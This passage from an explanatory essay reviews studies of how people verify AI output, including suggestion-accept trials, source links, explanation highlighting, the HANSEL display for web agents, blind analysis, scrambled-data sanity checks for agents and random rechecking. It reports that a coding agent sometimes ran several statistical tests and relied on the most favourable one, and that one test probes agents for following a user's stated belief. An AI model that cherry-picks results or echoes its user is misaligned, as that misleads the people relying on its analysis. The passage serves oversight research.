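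*Think Before You Accept* describes a randomised trial in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short data analysis proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one was wrong about what the results would mean, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason each time.

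| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The hit rate rose from 35% to 59%, while the false alarm rate did not rise. The students who gave reasons were therefore better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. About 32% of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, compared with 45% for the other group.

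Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion did not have this effect. A third group could accept all eight with one choice, and 32% did so, almost the same share as among students who had to make eight decisions without reasons. The drop from 31% to 16% in the table was not quite statistically significant.

Based on median times, each reason took about 22 seconds, or roughly three minutes of extra work for each additional flawed suggestion that a student rejected. But half the suggestions in this trial were flawed, far more than a student would normally see. If only one in 20 were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the extra work would take about half an hour per additional flawed suggestion rejected. Students who saw so few flaws might also put less thought into their reasons.

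Many of the reasons were already thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote reasons like "worth adding", and some students gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Some had searched for the source, and others relied on what they knew of the subject. One objected that the theory "contradicts stronger evidence that active effort improves learning". Another 24 rejected the suggestion because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One student asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?"

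The researchers counted all these rejections as successes, but some reasons were better than others. The student who knew the research on learning had evidence from outside the proposal, whereas a student who rejects whatever contradicts their own hypothesis will also reject true findings. The researchers suspect that students who already know the literature benefit most from having to give reasons, but they could not test this because the activity was anonymous.

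They also can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time or of taking the request as a hint that something was wrong. Students did not reject more of the sound suggestions, which counts against a simple rise in suspicion. The activity was ungraded, and the researchers did not measure whether the final proposals were better.

### Showing sources, explanations and contradictions

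Evidence that users can inspect might be a better check on an answer than their own memory. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults. Participants answered hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

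| Theta's response included | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67% | 78% | 0.9 minutes |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 minutes |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.4 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.4 minutes |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. About 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 50% of all Theta's answers. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that more than half of people had got wrong in a pilot test.

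Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so participants became slightly better than chance at telling them apart. They spent about half a minute longer on the wrong ones. They also became more confident, even when Theta was wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37% of the questions right if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, which real chatbots don't always provide.

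Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The response about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. A contradiction helps because a reader can find it without knowing the subject. But the comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

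#### Explanations that help only when the answer is easy

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies, choosing from five options such as surgeon or professor. An AI made a prediction first. For about half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction.

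The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed when they classified it without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty was 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over the five options. The biographies that the AI got wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% agreed.

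On the easy biographies, people given explanations accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than people without them. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people given explanations accepted slightly more wrong predictions. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues think that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against. They did not test this directly, but it fits the calculator results, where students noticed an impossible age far more often than an inflated tuition fee.

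People who saw the wrong prediction were more likely to choose it, even on easy biographies, with or without an explanation. The experiment used only one task and one kind of explanation. The researchers mention an earlier study with mazes in which explanations did help on harder tasks, because they made the AI's answer easier to verify. Explanations may therefore be more useful for tasks that are laborious to do but easy to check than for tasks where several answers seem plausible.

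#### Live evidence from a web agent

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs of web agents and found that an average run had about 12 steps, of which only 3 mattered for verifying the answer. The paper's system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to select the pages that the agent relied on, reopens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. If an agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the city in the search box and change it.

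Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, using HANSEL for half and an ordinary display for the other half. The ordinary display showed the answer, links to the pages and a list of the agent's steps.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time per correctly answered task | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Right when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
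| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL saved participants time and effort, but neither difference in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. The new display in the earlier *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had a similar effect.

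The recordings suggest one reason for caution. With the ordinary display, participants who got the right answer began by redoing the task themselves in about a quarter of cases, but none did with HANSEL. Some judged the plausibility of the steps instead of the answer, looking only at whether the agent had taken the steps they expected and not at whether those steps were correct. HANSEL's selection also leaves out about 14% of the relevant pages, and a user who trusts the selection may not notice a gap.

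### Hiding the result until the work is finished

With all these changes, the user still compares the output with what they believe. Blind analysis, by contrast, keeps analysts from seeing how a result compares with their expectations while they can still change it. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) reports that the method had become widely used in those fields over the previous decade.

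One way to hide a result from the analyst is to add a secret number to it. Suppose theory predicts 100. Software picks a random number, say 7.3, and adds it to every result without showing it to the analyst. The result so far is 96.8, but the screen shows 104.1. The analyst then corrects a calibration fault, which lowers the result by 2.0, so the screen shows 102.1. The size of the change is real, so the analyst can still find bugs and compare versions of the analysis, but can't tell whether the correction moved the true result closer to 100 or further away. Once the analyst has settled the method and finished looking for faults, the software reveals the secret number, and the team reports the true result, 94.8.

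Without the secret number, the analyst would have watched the result move from 96.8 to 94.8, away from the prediction, and might have kept looking for a fault that would bring it back. Feynman suspected physicists of doing this when they measured the electron's charge after Millikan. Klein and Roodman call the evidence that such bias has affected past measurements "at least circumstantial". They think the problem has become more serious because experiments are now more expensive and harder to repeat.

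MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, proposed in *Nature* that other sciences should use the method more. A computer alters the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). In psychology, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, the procedure needs at least two parties. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst uses the disguised version to design the analysis. The manager reveals the outcome only after the analyst has settled on a plan.

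Blind analysis removes a reason to search unevenly for errors, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone finds them. It would not have corrected Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air. It also would not have revealed the swapped groups in the hospital trial, because the faulty code would have run the same way on disguised data.

These publications concern scientists analysing their own data, and applying the method to AI output is a proposal. The manager could ask the agent for its working with the growth figure hidden. She would check which files it used, how it combined the tables and whether it subtracted refunds before looking at the figure. She would therefore examine a report the same way whether it led to 5.5% or 2.1%. But reading the working every time would take much longer than glancing at the figure, and she would need to know that refunds matter. She would also not see an implausible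 figure, such as 48%, until the end.

### Testing the agent on scrambled data

A user who has no idea what the right answer is can still check whether an agent would reach the same conclusion from meaningless data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests based on this idea, for agents that receive a dataset and a yes-or-no question and carry out the whole analysis. The agent answers on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

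The researchers first run the agent many times on the real data, with small changes that should not affect a competent analyst. They may add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with labels such as "feature1", or begin the question with a statement that the answer is surely yes, or surely no. These statements test whether the agent follows the user's stated belief. The researchers then repeat the runs after shuffling the values in each column independently. This destroys any relationship between the columns, so the agent should find none.

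The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. A single positive answer could be luck, and an average over many runs guards against that. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on the real data with the spread on the shuffled data. It measures the area that the two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means the agent answers the same way whether or not the data contain anything. The researchers counted an overlap below 0.2 as a pass.

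They applied both checks to eleven published datasets. For each dataset, they ran GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the shuffled data.

| Result | Datasets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 5 | The yes is stable and depends on the data |
| Passed Yes, failed Overlap | 1 | The yes may not come from the data |
| Failed both | 5 | No evidence for a yes |

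For each of the eleven datasets, at least one run on the real data had produced a yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have got a yes to any of the questions, including those for the six datasets that failed at least one check. The dataset that failed only the Overlap check, on California schools, had an average answer of 55.8 and an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but an overlap of only 0.10, so it passed. A user who looked only at the averages would have trusted the schools result more, even though it failed the check.

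The agent sometimes gave a strong yes even on shuffled data. In some of these runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result. Asking the AI how stable a conclusion was did not help much. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent predict how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, and its predictions correlated only weakly with what happened (0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data).

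Most datasets needed only about five runs to settle the verdict, but the three closest cases needed far more, which is a real burden for a casual user. The checks also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. An agent that always forgets refunds, for example, will still give stable answers that differ from its answers on scrambled data. When the researchers made the comparison stricter by using data with a weak relationship instead of none, two datasets that had passed no longer did. They tested one agent on well-known datasets that may have been in its training data, and did not study whether people make better decisions with the results.

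### Rechecking a random sample

Selective scrutiny never tells users how many errors they accept, because they don't look at accepted outputs again. A random sample would. In the earlier example with 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, the user accepted 911, and 56 of those, or 6.1%, were wrong. If the user picks 50 of the 911 at random and rechecks them thoroughly, the expected number of errors is

50 × 0.061 ≈ 3

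Each accepted output has a 0.939 chance of being correct, so the chance that all 50 are correct is about 0.939⁵⁰, or 4%. The user therefore has roughly a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

The sample corrects only about 3 of the 56 errors. It is mainly useful for showing the user that the check misses errors, and what kind. It gives only a rough idea of how many. If the user finds three errors in 50, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%. Finding none doesn't prove there are none, since an error rate of almost 6% would still produce a clean sample one time in 20.

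With the better AI from the same example, 2.6% of accepted outputs are wrong. A sample of 50 contains 1.3 errors on average and has about a 73% chance of containing any. The user would need to recheck about 110 to raise that chance to 95%. Users of better systems therefore need larger samples, even though each recheck is less likely to find a mistake.

The recheck has to be thorough. If the user only glances at the 50 outputs, catching the same 10% of plausible errors and 95% of gross errors as before, the chance of finding any error falls from 96% to about 33%. In a thorough recheck, someone starts from the source files or redoes the work without seeing the first answer. If that takes 20 minutes per output, 50 outputs take about 17 hours, compared with about 300 hours for all 911. Users can sample more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm, as long as they allow for this when estimating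 the overall error rate.

The outputs to check also have to be chosen at random. A user who picks the ones that seem slightly odd is scrutinizing selectively again and will learn little about the rest.

Random rechecking in this form is a proposal. The closest evidence from people checking AI work comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers repaired more silent defects after learning how well their first solutions had actually performed. Rechecking a random sample would give users similar feedback about their own work.
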